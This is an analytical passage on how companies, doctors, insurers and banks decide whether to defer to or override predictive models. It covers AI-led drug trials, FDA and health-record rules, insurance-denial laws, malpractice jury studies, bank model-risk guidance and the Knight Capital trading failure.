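The chemists' own choices should be compared with the model's next 30 compounds, because the compounds they displaced would have come from even further down the list. The chemists' hit rate is 13 percentage points higher, but with so few compounds the true difference could be anywhere from 8 points against them to 34 in their favour. If the same rates held for five rounds, the range would narrow to between 4 and 23 points in their favour, and the company could confidently give them more of the budget. Even then, there would be too few rejected compounds to judge, with 5 hits in 50.

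The company risks little by running this test, even if the chemists choose badly. If all 30 of their choices had failed, it would have lost about five hits and gained 30 results from a region where the model had little data. By contrast, a hospital that tested its doctors by letting them override at random would put patients at risk.

For the comparison to be meaningful, the laboratory staff shouldn't know whether the chemists or the model chose each compound, and the company should define a hit before the results arrive. Hits from both sides should also go through the same later tests, because a test of binding alone would favour a model trained to predict binding, even if the chemists' compounds dissolved better and lasted longer in the body.

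If the chemists do better, the company should move slots to them only until the last compound on each side's list has about the same chance of success, because the chemists' thirtieth choice is probably worse than their first. The company should keep a few slots for whichever side is behind, since retraining can change the model and new chemists can take over a project.

### Three AI-led programmes

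No comparable test exists for the choice of a target. BenevolentAI, a British company, used its software to identify the Trk receptors as a cause of itch and inflammation in eczema, and designed an ointment called BEN-2293 to block them. According to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D*, 91 adults used the ointment or a placebo for 28 days. The ointment was safe but no better than the placebo at reducing eczema or itching.

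Outsourcing-Pharma's *Mixed results from latest study of BenevolentAI's dermatitis ointment* (2023) reports that the company pointed to a statistically significant effect in patients with eczema on more than 20% of their skin. Only 49 people had received the drug, and a company that examines enough subgroups will often find one that seems to benefit, so this was at most a reason for another trial. The target was not entirely new, since another firm, Creabilis, had tested a drug against one of the same receptors in eczema years earlier. Anyone reviewing the software's suggestion should have asked what became of that drug.

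Recursion, an American company that uses AI to find drugs, tested REC-994 against cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy* says that after a year, patients and doctors reported no improvement, although there were encouraging trends at the higher dose. Recursion continued the trial, and the trends disappeared. Recursion's statement, in Alliance to Cure's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025), gives most weight to the finding that patients who switched from placebo to the higher dose showed no sign of benefit.

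Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone furthest. Insilico's software proposed both its chemical structure and its target, a protein called TNIK. A trial split 71 patients into four groups of about 18, three on different treatment schedules and one on placebo. After 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 less. Even if none of the three schedules had worked, the best of them would have had a three in four chance of beating the placebo, so the measured benefit is probably too large.

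| Drug | Trial | Result | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEN-2293 | 91 patients, 28 days | Safe, no better than placebo | Failed in 2023; company reviewing the data |
| REC-994 | 62 patients, 12 months plus extension | Safe, early trends not sustained | Dropped in May 2025; licensed to a patients' group in May 2026 |
| Rentosertib | 71 patients, 12 weeks | Safe, possible gain in lung function | Final-stage trial announced in July 2026 |

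These results are weak evidence about whether the companies were right to defer to their software. People chose the disease, the dose, the length of each trial and the measure of success, and a mistake in any of these can make a drug fail even if its target is good. Suppose a drug has a 40% chance of passing a trial if the model's target is sound and a 10% chance if it isn't. A manager who thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of a sound target only from 50% to 40% after a failure. A success would raise it to 80%, but the manager still wouldn't know how the target the company's own scientists preferred would have done.

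Success rates would be better evidence, but comparing them requires many programmes. If 30% of the industry's drugs passed this stage and 40% of AI-led ones did, researchers would need about 170 AI-led programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to allow for AI companies choosing easier diseases or better-known targets.

### Starting and stopping a trial

A company should start a trial if the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost. If the trial costs $40 million and success is worth $200 million, the chance of success must exceed 20%. If a model forecasts a 15% chance, scientists need evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 to justify going ahead. Such weak evidence is easy to find when people want to find it, and a company that has spent years on a drug usually wants to, so it should have someone outside the project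 estimate the ratio.

Mistakes in the other direction stay hidden, because a company never learns whether a drug it abandoned would have worked. REC-994 is unusual because a patients' group is still studying it. Alliance to Cure's *REC-994 Assets Transferred* reports that the group took over the trial data, stored samples and remaining drug from Recursion, and wants to find out who responded and why. Recursion's decision to stop and the group's decision to continue can both be reasonable on the same evidence. Recursion could spend its money on other drugs, while these patients have no drug made for their disease and so need less evidence to justify continuing. The group is starting with analysis and laboratory work, which cost far less than another trial.

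Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped the usual intermediate trial in China and went straight to the final stage, while preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Suppose an intermediate trial costs a fifth as much as the final one and would reliably expose a useless drug. Running it saves money on average if the chance that the drug is useless exceeds 20%, which is hard to rule out after 12 weeks of results from so few patients. But delay can harm patients with this disease, who typically live two to four years after diagnosis. People had to weigh the possible savings against that harm, because a ranking of targets or molecules doesn't account for either.

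Before any trial begins, the company should write down the model's forecast, its scientists' own forecast and the result that would make it stop. After twenty or thirty trials, it can compare the forecasts with what happened and see whether its scientists were right to disagree with the model. The American and European drug regulators have separate expectations once a model's output becomes part of the evidence for a drug's safety or effectiveness.

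## What health regulators and malpractice law require

American law is more lenient towards decision-support software when a doctor can check the basis for its recommendations. The FDA normally regulates software meant to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. One condition of the exemption is that the professional can check the basis for the program's recommendations, which opaque models may not meet.

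### The independent-review criterion

A program escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
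3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion addresses opacity, but many opaque models already fail the first. A neural network that analyzes X-rays, for example, is a device no matter how well its output is explained.

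The FDA issued the current guidance on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes for developers how the agency reads the law and which products it intends to pursue.

The main relaxation is for software that makes a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA took the third criterion to require a list of options, which was awkward when only one option made sense. According to the law firm Covington, the agency still reads it that way but has said it won't enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program could now recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, adds that the FDA no longer rules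 out risk scores.

Cooley says software that gives a single recommendation can qualify for the exemption itself. Covington instead describes a promise by the FDA not to enforce the law against such software, which is closer to the agency's wording. The difference matters to a developer because the FDA could withdraw that promise without any change in the law. The FDA also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate".

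### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA warns that automation bias can lead a doctor to follow incorrect advice, or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. The agency says the bias is worse in urgent decisions, because the doctor has too little time to consider other information. It therefore treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the fourth criterion, whatever documentation comes with it.

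In 2022 the FDA had attached this limit to the third criterion. Covington regards the move as a technical fix that leaves the policy unchanged, and notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. One of the FDA's examples gives a rough idea: a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may go unregulated, but it is a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

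Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That article is weak support, but later evidence backs part of the FDA's claim. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists often accepted wrong ratings that they believed came from an AI. British screening readers also missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. Neither result shows that urgency makes automation bias worse, as the FDA's rule assumes.

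### What developers have to disclose

For software that isn't time-critical, the FDA recommends giving the doctor four kinds of information:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, how to obtain them and how good they need to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of validation studies
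- facts about the patient at hand, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

The third item would help a doctor judge whether the training patients resembled their own patients, and the last would help them spot a mistyped blood pressure.

Nothing on the list requires a calculation that a person can follow, so an opaque model might pass. The FDA asks for the same background information whether a program is simple or complex, public or proprietary, and it accepts a summary of the general method, which can be machine learning.

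In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram, using her records and the radiologist's written report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and discloses its overall performance, and nobody has to act urgently on its suggestions. The FDA still classes it as a device because the doctor can't tell which facts it takes from the record and has no information about which variables most influenced the recommendation. The developer also hasn't given enough detail about the data for the doctor to judge whether the results apply elsewhere.

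Better documentation would fix the first two faults. To fix the third, the developer of an opaque model would probably add a post-hoc explanation, such as a feature attribution. It is unclear whether that would satisfy the FDA, since Covington notes that the guidance doesn't directly address how AI products can meet the criteria. It would also be a weak safeguard, because in the trials of explanations described earlier, experts did not reject more wrong outputs with an explanation than with the output alone. A developer could therefore meet the criterion without helping experts override the model when it is wrong.

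The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. A useful test would be to plant errors in realistic cases and count how many of them doctors catch with and without the documentation.

### A sepsis score under the four criteria

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model is a large set of decision trees. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses from the patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis, and it alerts a nurse when that estimate passes 10%.

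The sepsis model's inputs may satisfy the first criterion, because the FDA generally doesn't count vital signs taken at separate moments as a pattern. They would fail it if the model analysed hourly readings of heart rate and oxygen. The model meets the second criterion because the information is medical. It fails the third because a sepsis alert is a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is time-critical. For these two reasons, the FDA includes an alarm for sepsis or stroke in its examples of devices.

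| Software | FDA's treatment | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert from the patient's record | Device | Specific and urgent |
| Deterioration alert from hourly heart rate and oxygen | Device | Analyses a pattern, and is urgent |
| Risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device | Urgent |
| Long-term risk of the same events | Rules not enforced | Doctor can review the basis |
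| Risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | Rules not enforced | Doctor can review the basis |

A sepsis alarm would fail to qualify for the exemption even if it used a published formula that a doctor could work out on paper, so opacity doesn't decide that case, although the law seems at first to depend on it. Opacity can decide the transplant case because the team has time to examine the reasons for a forecast, and a developer who didn't provide those reasons would lose the exemption.

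Turning off the alarm but still displaying the score might not keep the software from being classed as a device either. The FDA says a program that uses daily readings to predict which heart failure patients will need hospitalization is also a device, and it cites urgency as one reason.

### How opaque devices reach hospitals

A program that fails the criteria is regulated as a device rather than banned. Its developer usually has three routes to market. Most moderate-risk devices go through a 510(k) submission, which must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, which creates a category that can include later products. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

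Sepsis models have used two of these routes. In April 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo request for Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk. Two years later, the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's model through the 510(k) route.

None of these routes requires a doctor to be able to follow the calculation. The FDA reviews the developer's stated purpose for the device and how well it performs in suitable patients. This is close to London's view that careful evidence of accuracy for a defined use can justify an opaque system. The exemption is closer to Rudin's view because it depends on the doctor being able to examine the reasons, but it doesn't require an interpretable model.

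FDA authorization of a device doesn't settle whether a hospital should defer to it. A study can show that a device ranks patients well without showing that doctors who use it make better decisions, or that it works at a hospital with different patients. The device may also change after authorization. A developer can ask the FDA to approve planned updates in advance, so a hospital should find out whether its supplier has such a plan.

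The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because opacity makes flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes extra monitoring that ignores how risky a product is. Requirements should depend on risk, but the hospitals have a stronger case on the need for monitoring, since an upgrade to image-processing software multiplied the number of patients recalled by one breast-screening AI. Developers know when they have changed the model, but they can't do all the monitoring, because only the hospital knows that it has bought a new laboratory analyser or which patients turned out to be ill.

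### Transparency in health records

A second set of federal rules covers electronic health record systems, which the health department certifies. Hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts in Medicare payments. Since January 2025, a rule issued in early 2024 has required certified systems to give users 31 facts about any predictive model the system's vendor supplies. These include the model's purpose, the patients it is meant for, its inputs, how the vendor trained and tested it, and how often the vendor checks it. The rule applies whether or not the model is a medical device, and it doesn't require the vendor to publish the model's calculation.

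Such disclosures could have helped hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model. A doctor who saw antibiotics listed among the inputs would have had reason to distrust a score that rose after treatment began. A hospital that saw how Epic defined sepsis could have asked for a test against a different definition.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut in its certification rules. A hospital that wants the information should therefore use the purchase contract to require the vendor to provide it and report any changes. The hospital should also make sure the information reaches the people who use the score, because a doctor on a night shift is unlikely to look up 31 facts in a settings menu.

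### Limits on algorithmic insurance denials

Doctors may defer to a model when treating patients, but insurers increasingly need a person to make any decision to refuse payment.

A federal rule in force since January 2024 requires Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or another suitable professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help make these decisions, but can't end payment for a nursing-home stay just because the algorithm predicted that the stay would be over by then. The plan must look at the patient's actual condition, and the plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit say UnitedHealth failed to do this. The agency proposed further safeguards specific to AI in November 2024, but left them out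 of the final rule in April 2025.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further for the insurers it covers. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool must consider the patient's history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. Federal law generally prevents states from applying such rules to Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 wouldn't protect patients like those in the nH Predict case.

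The ban on relying solely on group data is hard to apply literally. As Bradford Hill pointed out, every prediction about a patient is based on data from earlier patients, and most models already use the patient's own facts as inputs. The requirement that a professional make the decision has more practical effect.

According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, eight other states passed laws in 2026 limiting insurers' ability to rely solely on AI or automated systems to deny or reduce coverage. California also passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI.

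An insurer can easily comply on paper with a law against relying solely on a model. If a reviewer signs 995 of every 1,000 denials that a model proposes, the record doesn't show whether the model was nearly always right or the reviewer hardly looked. A regulator could find out by having independent doctors review a random sample of the signed denials without seeing the model's output. If the doctors would have approved 100 of 500 sampled claims, the reviewer is missing far more errors than the five per 1,000 that were reversed.

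Doctors want human review to involve more than a signature. At its 2026 annual meeting, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy opposing the use of AI in place of physician review in coverage decisions, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. A 2025 AMA survey had found that 61% of physicians were alarmed by insurers' growing reliance on AI to decide whether to approve care in advance. Medicare is testing AI for such approvals in a pilot called WISeR, which Senate Democrats have tried to roll back.

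### AI evidence in drug applications

Drug regulators let companies decide whether to follow a model when choosing which molecules to make. They become involved when a company uses the model's output to support a claim about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that sets out seven steps for showing that a model is credible enough for such a use:

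1. Define the question the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's exact role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output can be trusted.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for its role.

The third step assesses the model's risk, which determines how much evidence the remaining steps require. Risk depends on the model's influence (how much weight its output carries beside other evidence) and on the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. The model has high influence and a wrong decision could be severe, so strong evidence is needed to support its use. In another, a model checks how full each vial is, but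 the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently. A badly filled vial could still harm someone, but the independent measurements reduce the model's influence, so the risk is lower.

If the model is inadequate for its role, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously or give it a smaller role. Adding a human reviewer reduces the model's influence only if the reviewer catches errors. If a doctor approves nearly every decision to send a participant home, the model has about as much influence as before.

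The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, and even final FDA guidance is usually only a recommendation.

In a reflection paper finalized in September 2024, the European Medicines Agency regards drug discovery as generally low in regulatory risk, because a poor model there mainly costs the company money. For later stages, the agency prefers interpretable models but accepts an opaque one if the developer can show that transparent models perform unsatisfactorily. The developer should then use explanation methods where possible. For a trial meant to prove that a drug works, the company has to freeze the model in advance and can't let it keep learning from the results. A reflection paper has no legal force, but it indicates what the agency's reviewers are likely to ask.

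The European agency has already accepted evidence from an AI tool. In March 2025 it issued a favourable opinion on AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies in trials of treatments for a fatty liver disease. The agency concluded that the tool's readings, when checked by one pathologist, varied less than the usual consensus readings of three pathologists. In January 2026 the two agencies published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, which include defining the model's role and matching the evidence to the risk.

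The European Commission's draft Annex 22 on AI in drug manufacturing, published for consultation in July 2025, is stricter. For uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only models that no longer learn and that always give the same output for the same input. That would exclude language models. The manufacturer would have to test the model on independent data, show that it does at least as well as the process it replaces, and record which features contributed to each test result. The manufacturer would also have to consider having the model output "undecided" when its confidence is low. This is a reject option like Chow's, with a trained person deciding those cases. The consultation closed in October 2025, and the annex has no force until the Commission adopts it.

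### What jurors make of a rejected flag

A regulator can approve a model without determining who pays when a patient is harmed. In an American malpractice case, a jury usually has to decide whether the doctor provided reasonable care, and an ignored alert can look like proof that they didn't.

In a randomized study published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people an account of a radiologist sued over a missed finding (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The finding was either a brain bleed that led to irreversible damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient. Some participants learned that an AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, some learned that the AI had missed it too, and some heard of no AI at all.

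Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that when the AI had flagged the finding, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed it, about half did so in the brain case and a little under two-thirds in the cancer case, similar to the shares when no AI was used. Agreeing with a wrong AI therefore gave the radiologist little protection compared with having no AI, but participants were considerably more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had rejected a correct one.

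Jurors in such a case see a biased sample of the AI's flags. Suppose the software flags 60 of 1,000 scans and only 10 of the 60 show a real bleed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses the other 50 flags spares those patients further tests, but jurors will never see those scans, because the patient who sues will be one whose flag was right.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the share who ruled against the radiologist. This is sensible, since a juror who knows that five in six flags are false has less reason to consider dismissing one careless. But a radiologist who ignored an obvious bleed was careless even if most of the software's flags are false.

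A follow-up study using the brain case varied how the radiologist had worked. In every version, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist still concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The patient suffered the same harm either way, so participants seem to have been judging how carefully the radiologist worked.

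That result gives a radiologist a legal reason to judge a scan before seeing the AI's output and then look again, though the second reading takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. Recording the reason for an override in the log at the time may help for the same reason. An entry such as "Flag at left edge checked, caused by patient movement" is better evidence of care than a dismissal with no explanation.

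These judgements came from individuals who read a short account. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, and many claims settle or never reach court. Both cases also involved severe harm and an abnormality that was actually present. The studies are good evidence that rejecting a flag changes how people assign blame, but the 72.9% figure does not estimate a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit.

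### How blame encourages deference

Patients could be harmed if doctors start deferring to models to protect themselves. Bernstein worries that they will order unnecessary follow-up scans and examinations, which cost money and cause anxiety.

McLaughlin and Spiess's account of blame can be used to estimate how far this might go. With the 1-to-9 weighting from the sepsis example, a radiologist concerned only with patients would order a follow-up test at a risk above 10%. Suppose every miss leads to a lawsuit, and the radiologist counts losing the suit as another 20 units. With a 50% chance of losing, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. If an AI's flag raises the chance of losing to 73%, that lowers the threshold to about 4%.

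In this example, fear of being sued lowers the radiologist's threshold for ordering follow-up tests, and the flag lowers it further, but by less. With these two chances of losing, the flag can never lower the threshold by more than about a third, however much the radiologist fears a lawsuit. But a hospital may read hundreds of thousands of scans a year, so even a small change in the threshold could mean many more needless tests. To detect the change, the hospital would have to count the follow-up tests that found nothing.

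Bettelheim cites work by Johns Hopkins researchers in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attributed this to a belief that the person using the technology controls it. That belief is least accurate when the model is opaque and the hospital requires its use.

Contracts can have the same effect. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Software that qualifies for the FDA exemption is also meant to leave the decision to the doctor, so its developer could point to that as well. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems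 do. There are still few precedents, and it is hard to prove which part of an opaque model was at fault.

### The AMA's liability proposal

In autumn 2026, the AMA tried to move some of this liability away from doctors. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) explains that the framework, released on October 13, would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Later that month, the AMA published a plan for dividing liability among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the plan also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover another's legal losses.

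NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on November 9 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. The laws would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable if a defective product harmed a patient. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants protection for physicians who used a product as intended, and wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

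The AMA's case is strongest where a doctor couldn't have caught the error. Its example is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician can't check the inputs. Making the developer or the hospital pay puts liability on a party that can fix the data feed. Disclosing the AI's error rate would help in court as well as in patient care, because jurors were less harsh when they knew it.

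Protecting every refusal to follow a model is harder to justify. It would remove the legal pressure to defer, but it would also protect doctors who dismissed an alert without examining the patient. If a model is right 90% of the time, careless refusals will harm more patients than they help. A narrower law could protect doctors who examined the patient and recorded a specific reason for their decision before the outcome was known, whether they followed the model or overrode it. Doctors would then have the same legal incentive to check outputs they agreed with as outputs they rejected.

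## What financial regulators and laws on automated decisions require

To help prevent losses, American bank supervisors asked banks in 2011 to track how often staff overrode a model and how those overrides turned out. They dropped that request in April 2026. Trading law requires firms to be able to halt their trading systems, and credit law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

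### Challenging a model under the 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which it defines as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need competence, the right incentives and enough influence, such as the power to delay a model's launch if they find a fault.

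Under the full text, which the OCC (2011) published as an attachment, banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides performed. If the override rate was high, or overrides consistently improved on the model, the model probably needed revision. This tracking is close to the count that Meehl wanted from clinicians, and banks were to use the results to judge the model.

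But a high override rate can also mean that staff are overriding badly, as most of the bail judges did. A bank can tell the difference only by looking at results. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have refused. If 4% of them default, compared with 5% of the borrowers the model approved, the officers probably have useful information that the model lacks. If 15% default, the officers are more likely to be at fault. When officers refuse people whom the model would have approved, the bank can't learn whether those people would have repaid, because of selective labels.

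The supervisors also noted that users are less likely to question a model's result when it benefits them. A loan officer paid by volume, for example, will contest refusals and leave overgenerous approvals alone. The supervisors therefore told banks to seek criticism from people outside the business that used the model, and to review every model at least once a year. They also told banks to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change. Two Sigma is not a bank, but this control might have prevented the unauthorized changes there.

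### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

The new approach matches the amount of checking to the risk and drops the requirement for a yearly review. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* bases a model's inherent risk on factors such as its complexity, assumptions and input quality, and its materiality on its purpose and how much of the bank's business relies on its output. A neural network that sets credit limits for millions of customers would need thorough testing. For a model that forecasts visits to a branch, the bank might only need to keep it on a list and watch for wider use.

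The OCC expects its *Model Risk Management* guidance (2026) to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on models. The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of the law or an unsafe practice. A bank therefore wouldn't be criticized merely for failing to count its overrides, but supervisors could act if bad overrides left it with too many risky loans.

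The agencies removed the passage on overrides. The new text mentions only "overlays" and adjustments, which a bank might use when a model's performance declines. An overlay changes many outputs at once, for example by raising every predicted default rate by a fifth, whereas a loan officer's override changes one decision. The agencies no longer ask banks to track overrides, but a bank can easily include this in its monitoring because the agencies kept effective challenge and the comparison of outputs with outcomes.

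Banks would be unwise to stop, because overrides can be right more than half the time and still lose money, as they did at the Chinese lender described earlier.

The agencies also ask for less explanation than before. In 2011, they wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. In the 2026 text, they call for "adequate" documentation and mention "interpretability measures" once, as an option alongside comparison with other models when assessing a model's theory is impractical. A bank can therefore use an opaque model if it tests the model well.

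The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). The agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of both. That request was still planned on July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it seems not to have appeared since. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate FDIC request about how the agency examines banks' information technology.

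### Reviewers who only click

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI (OCC, 2026). The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a system could do rather than to how advanced it is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

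The framework distinguishes a person who approves each action before it happens from one who watches a system and can intervene. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and that a high volume of approvals can make review ineffective. A reviewer who has to approve 1,000 loan decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. The Chinese loan officers interviewed each applicant for about half an hour, which would allow at most 16 interviews a day.

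The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions and access to markets in the highest of four risk tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements and that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. Since November 2, the OCC and the FDIC have been able to issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem, only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. An examiner who finds reviewers approving decisions without checking them can raise the problem but may not be able to demand that the bank fix it.

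The split between the two documents is odd for lenders, because the danger of a reviewer approving everything is the same whichever one applies. The April guidance, which covers a neural network that scores loan applications, no longer mentions overriding individual decisions. A language model that does the same job falls under the November framework, which has much more about what a human reviewer needs. A bank would do well to apply the stricter test to both models.

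Examiners had started asking about these matters before the framework appeared. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks about human oversight and "kill switches". By October they also wanted to know how banks could shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Stock market regulators had been working on how to stop automated systems for more than a decade.

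### Knight Capital and the power to stop

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The software was an order router rather than a learned model. People had written it to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges.

According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had written new code for the router and reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened, the setting switched on the old function on the eighth. That function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the count of shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks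 while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Staff couldn't diagnose the fault fast enough, even though they could inspect every line of the software.

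Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct market access to have automatic controls that block an order before it goes out if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must control these limits itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing automatically stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

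The EU has also required a kill function since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every trading venue it uses. It must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, and its monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. By the time Knight stopped, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. Automatic limits are therefore more useful than a button that someone has to decide to press.

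If a person has to decide, they should halt trading even on very weak suspicion of a fault. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so five more minutes cost about $51 million. If an unnecessary halt costs $200,000 in missed business, halting is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 0.2/(0.2 + 51), or about 0.4%. The advice is the opposite for a fund manager whose model has had a losing quarter, because the manager has weak evidence of a fault and plenty of time to look for more, while Knight's staff had strong evidence and no time.

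Neither the American nor the European rule requires a firm to explain why a model placed a particular order. European firms' compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and a regulator can ask for a description of a strategy. A firm could meet both requirements with a neural network whose individual trades nobody could explain. Putting controls ahead of explanations makes sense for stopping a runaway system, but such controls can miss a model that places orders of ordinary size for bad reasons, as the altered models at Two Sigma may have done.

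### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must generally notify them within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must also give the specific, principal reasons for the denial or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

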